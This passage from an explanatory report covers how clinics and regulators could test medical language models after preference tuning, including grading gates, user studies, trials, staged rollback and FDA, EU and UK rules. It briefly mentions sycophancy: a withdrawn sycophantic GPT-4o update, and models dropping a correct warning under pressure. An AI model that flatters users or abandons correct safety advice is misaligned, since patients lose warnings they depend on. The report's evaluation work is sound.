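They would also have to grade a random sample of replies to estimate how many errors the model grader misses. In a sample of 1,000, only about 50 would contain a serious error, so an estimated sensitivity of 70% would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. Feng and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by tightening the pass threshold according to the size of the human-graded sample. They designed their method to show that one model's failure rate is below a limit, and in their tests it performed noticeably worse than it would have if the grader's exact error rates had been known.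 *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small expert-graded set with a large model-graded one.

The more serious problem for preference tuning is that a grader may judge one version less accurately than the other. A missing warning can be harder to notice in a polished reply than in a clumsy one. If the grader catches 70% of the old version's errors but only 60% of the tuned version's, the true rise of 1.5 points looks like 0.3. The clinics should therefore estimate the grader's sensitivity separately for each version. Physicians' grades also contain errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these errors carry over into any estimate of a model grader's accuracy.

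*A Calibrated Instrument* describes two checks of whether the whole procedure works. The first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The second makes a comparison with a known difference, which the test should detect. For the second check, the clinics could delete the warning from enough of the old version's replies to raise the serious error rate by 2 points, then submit the altered replies as if they came from a new version. If the gate passes them, it is not ready for use.

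### Several criteria and several candidates

If a sound version must pass ten independent criteria and has a 90% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With five criteria, it is about 59%. Real criteria overlap, since a missed emergency is also a serious error, so the true chance is somewhat higher. For a 90% chance of passing all ten independent criteria, a sound version would need about a 99% chance on each, which would raise the number of messages the clinics need in the example from 4,200 to about 7,300.

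A version has to pass every measure to be released, so each test can use the full α and still control the risk of releasing a harmful version. A version that is too harmful on one measure has at most a 2.5% chance of passing it, so its chance of release is at most 2.5% however many other measures there are. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any number of user groups, including groups whose results are correlated. Statisticians often divide α by the number of tests because each extra test is another chance of a false success, but doing that here would only cause more of the sound versions to fail.

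Testing several candidates is different, because the developer needs only one to pass. With five checkpoints exactly at the margin, the chance that at least one passes is up to about 12%. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates, and the search released a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials. Dividing α by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. It is simpler to choose a single checkpoint using development messages, on which the developer can compare as many candidates as it likes.

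### Separating tuning from other changes

Developers seldom change only the weights. A new release may also include new instructions, a different search tool or an updated set of guidelines. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after any such change. The results show the clinics whether the new package as a whole is acceptable, but not which part of it caused a problem.

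They can find out by testing the parts in combination. Suppose the release includes a tuned checkpoint and new instructions that remind the assistant to look for emergencies. The serious-error rates are again invented.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Before tuning** | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| **After tuning** | 5.9% | 5.1% |

Tuning adds 0.8 or 0.9 percentage points to the error rate, but the new instructions offset most of that, so the whole package raises errors only from 5.0% to 5.1%. The safest option is the untuned checkpoint with the new instructions. Comparing only the old and new releases would not have tested that combination.

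If the tuned checkpoint also had more training, a useful control is a third version given the same amount of extra supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, as in the study by Kim and colleagues. Clinics that rent a model usually cannot get these intermediate checkpoints, so the developer has to run this comparison. Clinics can still test the versions before and after tuning in the same week, alternating between them, because a supplier may change a hosted model without notice.

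### Small losses over many updates

A version can pass a non-inferiority test and still be slightly worse than the one before it. Suppose each update raises the rate of serious errors by 0.3 percentage points. Such an update would pass the 4,200-message test about 62% of the time. Seven updates of this size would raise the rate from 5% to 7.1%, even though each is well within the 1-point margin. ChatGPT's everyday model had seven versions between March and October 2026.

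Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software, with a margin of 5 points on both sensitivity and specificity. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measures switched places with each update. Every loss was within the margin, but each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let the software decline steadily.

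Comparing every update with the original version alone also worked badly. In a second simulation, the proposed versions first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In the later phase, the policy approved bad updates because they still matched the original, even though this lost the improvements made since then. Requiring each update to be acceptable against all previously approved versions controlled the decline in the first simulation. But that policy was stricter, and in the second simulation the software performed best on average under the looser policy of testing against the latest version.

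A reasonable compromise is for clinics to require that the tuned version be non-inferior to both the version now in use and a fixed reference version. They should replace the reference only when a later version proves clearly safer, and the margin against it should not grow with each update. This adds a third set of replies to grade for every test. Clinics also need access to the reference for as long as they use it, so those that rent their model should ask the supplier to keep that version available.

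Each new test also adds another chance of passing a harmful version by luck. At 2.5% per test, seven updates that were all exactly at the margin would give about a 16% chance of at least one false pass. Zhang et al. and Balachandran both suggest setting a limit on the total chance of a false pass and dividing it among the planned updates. The clinics would then need more messages per test or fewer updates.

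## When must a tuned model be tested with clinicians and patients?

A tuned model needs to be tested with people whenever tuning could change how they use its advice. Preference tuning often could, because it changes how the advice sounds. Trials that measure patient outcomes need so many patients that few updates could ever be tested this way. The main studies with people show how much can go wrong between a good answer and a good decision, but they don't show how much tuning adds, because none compared a model before and after preference tuning.

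### What offline grading cannot show

An offline test uses messages that have already been written. The patient with the swollen calf mentioned her knee operation, so a grader can check how each version's reply took it into account. Another patient might mention only the calf, and the operation would then come up only in answer to a follow-up question. A version tuned towards replies that people like might produce fewer of these questions, because they delay the answer. A test with fixed messages would not show what information was missed as a result.

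Grading also assesses only the model's reply, so it cannot show whether a clinician catches a missing warning, whether the patient follows the advice, or whether clinicians read drafts less closely after six months of good ones.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much of a model's medical knowledge fails to reach a user's decision. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

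Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts suggest two separate problems. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Second, users struggled to pick out the right suggestion. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34% were relevant, compared with 39% of those users listed at the end, so users chose little better than at random.

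Some failures came from the models themselves. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. An offline test with several wordings of each message could catch that kind of inconsistency, but not the two losses above.

The participants were role-playing, and someone with a real headache knows more about it and has more reason to read carefully. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. They also compared whole chat models with other sources of information, so their results don't isolate the effect of tuning. Repeating the experiment with a model before and after tuning would be fairly cheap. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, and the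 600 responses collected for each model would be enough to detect a change of about 8 percentage points in the share of people choosing the right course of action.

### Simulated patients and shadow deployment

Simulated patients cost even less than volunteers. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing each participant. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. How hard a scenario was for simulated users was only weakly related to how often real people chose the wrong course of action, and unrelated to how often they missed the condition. Simulated patients are therefore poor for estimating how well real patients will do, but they are good for finding failures, such as a model withdrawing a warning under pressure.

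Trained actors are closer to real patients, and Google has used them to test AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its research chatbot for medical consultations. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, specialists compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios that spanned several visits, and AMIE was non-inferior in management reasoning. But actors work from a memorized medical history, and ignoring the advice cannot harm them.

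Shadow deployment tests the tuned version on real cases without exposing patients to it. The tuned version drafts a reply to every incoming message, but clinicians see only the old version's draft. Physicians grade the hidden drafts later, and the clinics can check them against what happened to the patients, such as a clot that a hospital found the same week. Unlike the paired offline test, shadow deployment uses new messages and ordinary operating conditions, including missing records and slow servers.

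A shadow deployment still cannot show how anyone would react to the new drafts. It also cannot follow a conversation past the first reply, because the patient's next message responds to the old version's reply. If a hidden draft flags an emergency that the live reply missed, someone ought to act on it, so the clinics need a same-day check for such cases, and the hidden version affects care whenever that check leads to a phone call.

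### Supervised pilots

In a supervised pilot, patients or clinicians use the new version while someone is ready to intervene. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults at a Boston primary care practice chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses, and the patient's doctor received a transcript.

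A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it for any of four reasons fixed in advance: a risk of harm to the patient or others, marked distress, potential for clinical harm, or the patient's own request. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment to check that the supervision was working. No supervisor had to stop a conversation during the study. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the version published in *The Lancet* mentions one hallucination and five cases that needed clinical clarification.

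There were no stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because the servers were slow, so the upper limit for each version is about 6%. Clinic staff had also screened out patients who needed emergency care, so the study provides little evidence of how AMIE would handle a message like the one about the swollen calf.

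AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. That figure may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases analysed, and the doctor who made the diagnosis had often read AMIE's list beforehand.

The study also included a small shadow test. AMIE wrote a management plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw. Physicians later compared these plans with the doctors' own without knowing which was which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE used general Gemini models with no medical fine-tuning, so the study tested a whole product and not the effect of tuning.

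Live supervision by a physician is expensive, and other services supervise less closely. According to Brodeur and colleagues, physicians rate every reply from Alan Health's chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, and the team behind Therabot monitors all its replies and contacts patients after an unsuitable reply. In clinics where a model drafts messages to patients, a clinician already reads every draft. But the pilot also has to test how carefully the clinician reads them, so a second person needs to check a sample of the messages sent.

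### Trials randomized by patient or clinician

Randomization lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the version people used. In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients*, Hwang and Lee (2026) randomized 45 dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals to standard care or one of two chatbots. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same knowledge base, but only one used the patient's own clinical data. After four weeks, patients using the personalized version reported less unmet need for information about medicines and diet than those using the general one (2.93 against 3.86 on a five-point scale). The personalized version's advantage over standard care was not statistically significant.

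Of these studies, this one is the closest to a trial of tuning because it isolated one component. Comparing checkpoints from before and after tuning, instead of the two chatbots, would isolate tuning in the same way. But the study measured how informed patients felt, not their health.

The largest study of patient outcomes took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the notes of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, and displays a green, yellow or red signal. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), the first version gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The second, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. OpenAI, which took part in the study, reports that across 39,849 visits, clinicians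 with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

A later randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, or death. Physicians judged each case without knowing the clinician's group.

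| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Failure was slightly more common with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without, while at another the split was 310 to 723. If patients at some clinics were more likely to do badly, the raw comparison could easily hide a small benefit. The trial randomized 103 clinicians, which makes chance imbalances like this much more likely than randomizing the 9,691 patients would have.

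Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI Consult group as better, with odds ratios of about 1.7, but there was no clear change in outcomes. The way clinicians responded to warnings may partly explain this. The reviewers considered 91.8% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% fully and ignored 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since few of the alerts were bad, most of these unjustified decisions must have involved good advice that the clinician ignored or only partly followed. Neglect of good advice was therefore a more common problem in this trial than over-reliance, which gets more attention.

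The trial does not establish that AI Consult is as safe as usual care, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge. They had not set a non-inferiority margin in advance, and the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Because the trial compared the whole product with no AI, it also cannot separate the effect of GPT-4o's tuning from that of its instructions or the traffic-light display.

The University of Birmingham describes the Penda trial as one of the first anywhere to test whether generative AI improves results for patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also report randomized trials. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a trial comparing Google's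 conversational AI with standard practice at Included Health, a US provider. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that trial as ongoing.

### Why a trial cannot follow every update

Suppose the clinics want to detect a rise in treatment failure from 4% to 5% after tuning. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a trial that randomizes individual patients needs

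n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700 visits per arm

If the trial randomizes clinicians instead, it needs more visits, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The intra-clinician correlation ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. With m visits per clinician, the required number grows by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

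With 500 visits per clinician and a correlation of just 0.01, the design effect is 5.99, so each arm needs about 40,000 visits from about 80 clinicians. Adding visits from the same clinicians helps very little, because each arm needs at least 67 clinicians (6,700 × 0.01) however many patients each one sees.

The two arms together need about 80,000 visits, which would take 19 months at clinics with 50,000 visits a year. If the model were updated as often as ChatGPT was in 2026, about 16 more versions would appear before the trial ended, and the result would describe a version that nobody used any more.

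The Penda trial's model was also superseded before the paper was accepted, even though enrolment took only 12 weeks. The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Instant by the time the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for a point in time. They also cite simulations suggesting that a trial of rare events such as admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

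Randomizing patients would bring the clinics back to 6,700 visits per arm, or about three months of work. Penda's researchers rejected that design because a clinician cannot realistically avoid carrying what she learns from the tool into visits without it. The problem is smaller, but still present, when both arms use an assistant. A clinician who sees drafts from both versions will probably trust them about equally. If the tuned version's smoother drafts make her less watchful, she will be less watchful with the old version's drafts too, and the trial will underestimate the harm.

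### What waiting costs

The Penda results support requiring trials. An earlier study had found fewer errors, and reviewers rated treatment plans as better, but the trial could not show that fewer patients had bad outcomes. The Oxford experiment gives similar reason for caution about assistants that patients use directly, and Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release in healthcare. In both cases, a developer who relied on graded answers would have expected better results than the studies found.

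Delay can also harm patients. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her recognize the importance of a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. A specialist confirmed a heart problem. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. One case cannot show how often this happens, but if the tool does cut diagnostic errors by 16%, each month of delay leaves some patients with a wrong diagnosis that it would have prevented. The tool is also cheap, at about four US cents per patient in the trial.

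This argument is much stronger for a first assistant than for an update. If the clinics already use an assistant, delaying the update withholds only the improvement over the current version. Suppose the current version prevents 20 serious errors per 1,000 visits and the tuned one would prevent 21. Over 25,000 visits, a six-month delay to the update would lead to 25 more serious errors, whereas having no assistant would lead to 500 more. If the developer tuned the model only to make its answers more welcome, the update may have no clinical benefit. Delay matters more when an update fixes a known danger, because patients remain exposed to that danger until the update is released.

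### Which changes need a study with people?

The clinics could base the amount of evidence they require on how much a change might alter what people do. They should write these rules down before tuning starts, along with the other pass criteria. One possible set of rules is below.

| Change | Evidence needed before wide release |
|---|---|
| Fix for a specific error, with other replies almost unchanged | Offline gate |
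| New tuning that leaves length, tone and the number of questions about the same | Offline gate, then staged release |
| New tuning that clearly changes any of these | Offline gate and a user experiment, then staged release |
| New base model or new access to patient records | Offline gate, user experiment and shadow deployment, then staged release |
| New kind of user, such as patients instead of clinicians | User experiment and supervised pilot |
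| Replies that go to patients without a clinician reading them | Shadow deployment, supervised pilot and a randomized trial |

The second and third rows differ in things the clinics can measure offline, including how long the drafts are, how often they ask a question, how firmly they give advice and where the warning appears. A shift of more than 10% in any of these could trigger a user experiment, though the threshold is a matter of judgement. Much preference tuning on clinicians' or patients' votes would probably cross it, because people tend to vote for these qualities.

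The experiment can be small and needs no patients. The clinics could remove the warning from some of each version's drafts, then ask clinicians to edit all the drafts. If clinicians notice 90% of the missing warnings in the old version's drafts but only 80% in the tuned version's, about 200 altered drafts per version would be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if each clinician edits many drafts. The clinics could then estimate how often a faulty draft would go out unchanged, which they cannot learn from offline grading.

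If five updates each lengthen the drafts by 8%, each one stays under the threshold, but together they make the drafts 47% longer. The clinics should therefore compare each new version with the last one they tested with people.

### Staged release and rollback

Staged release gives the new version to a few users first and widens access only if nothing goes wrong. A European university hospital introduced an assistant for searching and summarizing patient records this way. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, reports that 28 physicians tried it for a month before the hospital opened it to everyone, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months. Users volunteered less feedback after the pilot, but a fall in complaints may only mean that people have stopped reporting problems. Yuksel takes the drop in feedback as a sign that hospitals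 also need automated monitoring.

Apart from anything regulators require, the clinics could monitor a release by letting the tuned version draft replies to a random sample of messages and having physicians grade every draft. Suppose the clinics receive about 1,000 messages a week and sample 5% of them. After four weeks, physicians would have graded about 200 drafts. If the old rate of serious errors was 5%, the clinics would expect about 10 serious errors at that rate. Before the release, they would decide to withdraw the version if physicians found 17 or more.

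| True rate of serious errors | Chance of withdrawal after 200 drafts |
|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | About 2% |
| 6% | About 10% |
| 10% | About 79% |

The rule would probably detect a doubling of serious errors but would usually miss a rise of one percentage point. Staged release therefore guards against large, unexpected problems, including those caused by how people use the drafts. It cannot replace the offline gate, which the clinics can run on enough cases to detect smaller changes.

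A withdrawal rule is useful only if the clinics can carry it out. The old version has to stay available, with its instructions and search tools, and someone on duty needs the authority to switch back without calling a meeting. The software must also record which version wrote each draft. Even in a careful study, the Penda trial, a configuration error briefly gave AI Consult to some clinicians in the control group before the team corrected it.

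Switching back to an earlier version changes only future replies. By the time OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, people had already read its advice. If the clinics withdraw a version because it leaves out emergency warnings, a clinician has to reread the replies it drafted and phone any patient who should have been told to come in.

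## Is there an accepted standard for such a gate?

There is no accepted standard that a medical language model must meet after preference tuning. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain expect medical device makers to check changes that could affect safety. But they mostly let the maker choose the pass criteria, and some medical assistants fall outside device law. A non-binding discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to describing such a gate.

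### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026, with 26 questions for the public. The agency says that the paper is not draft guidance and does not tell device makers what evidence they will need. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks that the tests before release fit existing rules and that only the monitoring ideas may need new powers.

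Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that there were more than 500. On 3 November, Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, still described the policy as planned. It may take a while to develop. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

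In the new paper, the FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department is high. Riskier functions would need more evidence, but Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much for any part of the grid.

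The clinics' message assistant would be hard to place. Relying on Draft A could leave a blood clot untreated, even though the question about ibuprofen looks minor and all the advice in the draft is sound. The clinics would have to place the assistant by the most dangerous messages it is likely to receive. Preference tuning could also move it along the first axis, since raters may reward replies that tell patients firmly what to do. A more directive version might then need stronger evidence than the previous one, even if its stated purpose stayed the same. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such a reply less directive. The agency would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions.

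The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the grid in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but objects that it lacks clear criteria. Two makers could place similar products differently, and sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around them. Tuning would create the same temptation, because a developer could soften the wording of advice to lower its place on the grid without making the advice safer.

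### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering tests similar to those for doctors, who pass exams and practise under supervision but aren't tested on every possible case beforehand. A device would first be benchmarked on large numbers of test cases outside the clinic. Its performance would then be confirmed clinically, using methods such as old patient records, shadow deployment, trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases and prospective studies, though not every device would need a prospective study.

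Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarking could cover. They match the core set of gate measures fairly well.

| Failure the gate should count | Where it fits in the FDA's list |
|---|---|
| Missed emergencies and false alarms | Recognition and escalation, with errors in both directions |
| Unsuitable refusal | Staying within scope, where refusing too much also fails |
| Withdrawing a correct warning under pressure | Partly under resistance to over-reassurance, partly under long conversations |
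| Serious errors and omissions | Spread over clinical knowledge, information gathering and dosing |
| Dangerous overconfidence | Calibration and uncertainty |
| Poor results for one group of patients | Subgroup performance |

The other elements cover communication and some systems' ability to carry out multi-step tasks. Communication includes automation bias, users' tendency to trust a machine too readily, which offline grading of the clinics' drafts would not detect.

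The FDA also describes how makers should run the tests. They would set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance and use expert graders who are independent of both the device maker and the model developer. Models used as graders would also have to be independent, so a developer could not grade a tuned model with its own reward model. This would improve on current practice, though graders from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

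Comparing a device with a doctor works better for a new product than for an updated one. A doctor who learns a warmer bedside manner doesn't usually get worse at diagnosis, but in the infertility study, preference tuning made the model's initial diagnoses much worse while barely changing its treatment choices. A tuned model therefore needs the whole assessment again, including tests of abilities that nobody meant to change.

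Where a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician. A tuned version could meet that standard and still be much worse than the version it replaces. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's successor could score 16 points lower on HealthBench Professional and still beat the physicians' written answers. The FDA also suggests retesting modified devices on the same capabilities. As Innolitics describes it, periodic retests would use the pre-release thresholds, so a device could get worse and still pass.

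The paper does not provide those thresholds either. Lenz notes that it does not discuss how makers of generative devices should derive their acceptance criteria, and argues that this question should come before the choice of tests. The FDA also asks for advice on sample sizes, since some of the clinical studies may be too small to show effectiveness in the traditional way.

### When a supplier changes the model

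Few makers of medical software train their own language models. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory panel, explains that foundation models (general models that many products share) are not usually medical devices, and that other companies usually adapt them for medical use. A supplier can therefore retune a model for millions of ordinary users and change a medical product as a side effect.

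The FDA would test the finished product that users see, not the foundation model alone, so a good HealthBench score in a system card would not be enough. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists several parts that may change after release, including the model, prompts, guardrails and interface. The developer would still have to compare the checkpoints from before and after tuning to find out whether tuning caused a decline.

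The FDA has not decided what should happen when a supplier updates a model. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for handling changes in general range from documenting the change in the device maker's quality system to getting FDA authorization before it takes effect. The agency also asks how device makers can detect a supplier's update. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls. A contract could require the supplier to give notice and keep the old version available, both of which a gate requires.

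Another idea is a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing the confidential information. Innolitics reports that the FDA's list of possible contents includes the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, results for subgroups and commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that the file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to show that their products are safe and effective.

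A master file would be a good place for the evidence that outsiders now lack. A developer could record who supplied the preferences, whether the reward and the health tests share any rubrics, and how the model scored just before and after tuning. But the scheme is voluntary, and the FDA concedes in its own question about it that developers have little incentive to disclose. The clinics could not read the file, so they would have to trust the FDA's review or ask the supplier for the same results.

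### Could a change control plan hold the gate?

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. Changes that follow the plan don't need to be submitted for a new review. Plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, final guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. If the clinics' assistant were a medical device, its maker might fill them in as follows.

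| Part of the plan | What the maker might write |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retune the assistant every three months on clinicians' choices between drafts, for the same purpose and the same users |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Test one tuned checkpoint on 4,200 unseen messages against the version in use and a fixed reference version, and keep the old version if the new one misses any limit |
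| Assessment of the impact | Explain how tuning could weaken emergency warnings and how the tests would detect this |

The second row is a validation gate. At the FDA's 2024 advisory panel, a speaker who also wrote the Innolitics article compared these plans to software development where "you're getting your tests pre-approved". A plan has an important advantage over a developer's private rule because an outside reviewer sees the limits before anyone knows the results. The law also allows the FDA to require performance standards for changes made under a plan.

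The maker still proposes the limits, and the guidance gives no acceptable rate of missed emergencies. A plan also has to describe changes specifically enough for the maker to test them. "Retune on clinicians' choices" might qualify, but "adopt whatever model our supplier releases next" probably would not. If tuning changed the tone so much that clinicians read drafts less carefully, a plan with only offline tests would miss this. The maker could add a user experiment to the protocol, though this would slow updates somewhat.

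Plans also only partly protect against a slow decline over many updates. Under the 2022 law, a company seeking to show that its new device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one modified later under a plan. This prevents one product's decline from lowering the standard for the next. Within a single product, the maker itself must guard against decline, for instance by using the fixed reference version in the table.

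### Assistants outside device law

None of this applies unless the assistant is a medical device. US law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from that category, and the FDA updated its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the FDA considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgement, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so an assistant that advises patients directly does not qualify.

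The clinics' drafting tool might qualify for the exclusion, because a clinician reads every draft. But independent review can be difficult. A clinician can check Draft A's advice on ibuprofen, but the draft doesn't mention clots, so she would have to return to the patient's message and notice the danger herself. Tuning could make such review harder by favouring short, confident drafts without reasons, which might weaken the basis for excluding the software from device law.

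Whether a product that patients use directly counts as a medical device depends heavily on what the company says it is for. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, although a patient with a swollen calf could easily use it for both. The FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as devices. Covington calls this a threshold question for many developers, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the agency to answer it before applying the grid.

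It is unclear how many regulated products exist. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics describes an FDA clearance from December 2025 for UpDoc. In UpDoc, a language model handles the conversation, while medical decisions follow a fixed protocol. Both reports may be right if UpDoc had been cleared but was not yet on sale. UpDoc's design limits the damage preference tuning could do, because changing how the model talks would not change the protocol.

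More open-ended products are in development. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* names two that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. The FDA gave both a Breakthrough designation in 2026, which speeds up development and review but is not approval. If the agency reviews such products before it writes guidance, the first pass marks may come from decisions on individual products, as the first change control plans did.

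### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires most software that informs diagnosis or treatment to have a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that inspects devices and their makers. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. Makers of other certified devices must report plans for substantial changes to their quality system or product range. Devices still on sale under the older rules lose their transitional status if the maker significantly changes their design or purpose. Tuning a model could trigger any of these rules, but the maker must first judge whether the change is big enough.

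The EU's AI Act adds a rule that looks more like a gate. Developers of high-risk systems, which include most AI devices that a notified body must assess, have to test them before release against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. The system needs a new assessment if the developer later makes a substantial modification, meaning one that was not part of the original assessment and affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the developer planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial, so the EU has something similar to a change control plan.

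The Act requires thresholds that suit the system's purpose but does not specify them. A developer could comply with a limit on missed emergencies or with a much weaker test, and assessors would have to judge which is appropriate. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new starting dates for these duties on high-risk systems. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

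A hospital that tunes a model itself may also have duties under European law. Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties, and the medical device rules contain a similar provision. A hospital that only chose between drafts would probably not count as the developer, but one that trained its own version on those choices might.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device under regulations from 2002, which predate language models. In 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules. The commission does not approve products, and its recommendations cannot become a pass mark until the MHRA or Parliament acts on them. The MHRA had already agreed principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada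 in 2023. The principles call for plans to be specific, evidence-based and proportionate to the risk, but they contain no numerical limits.

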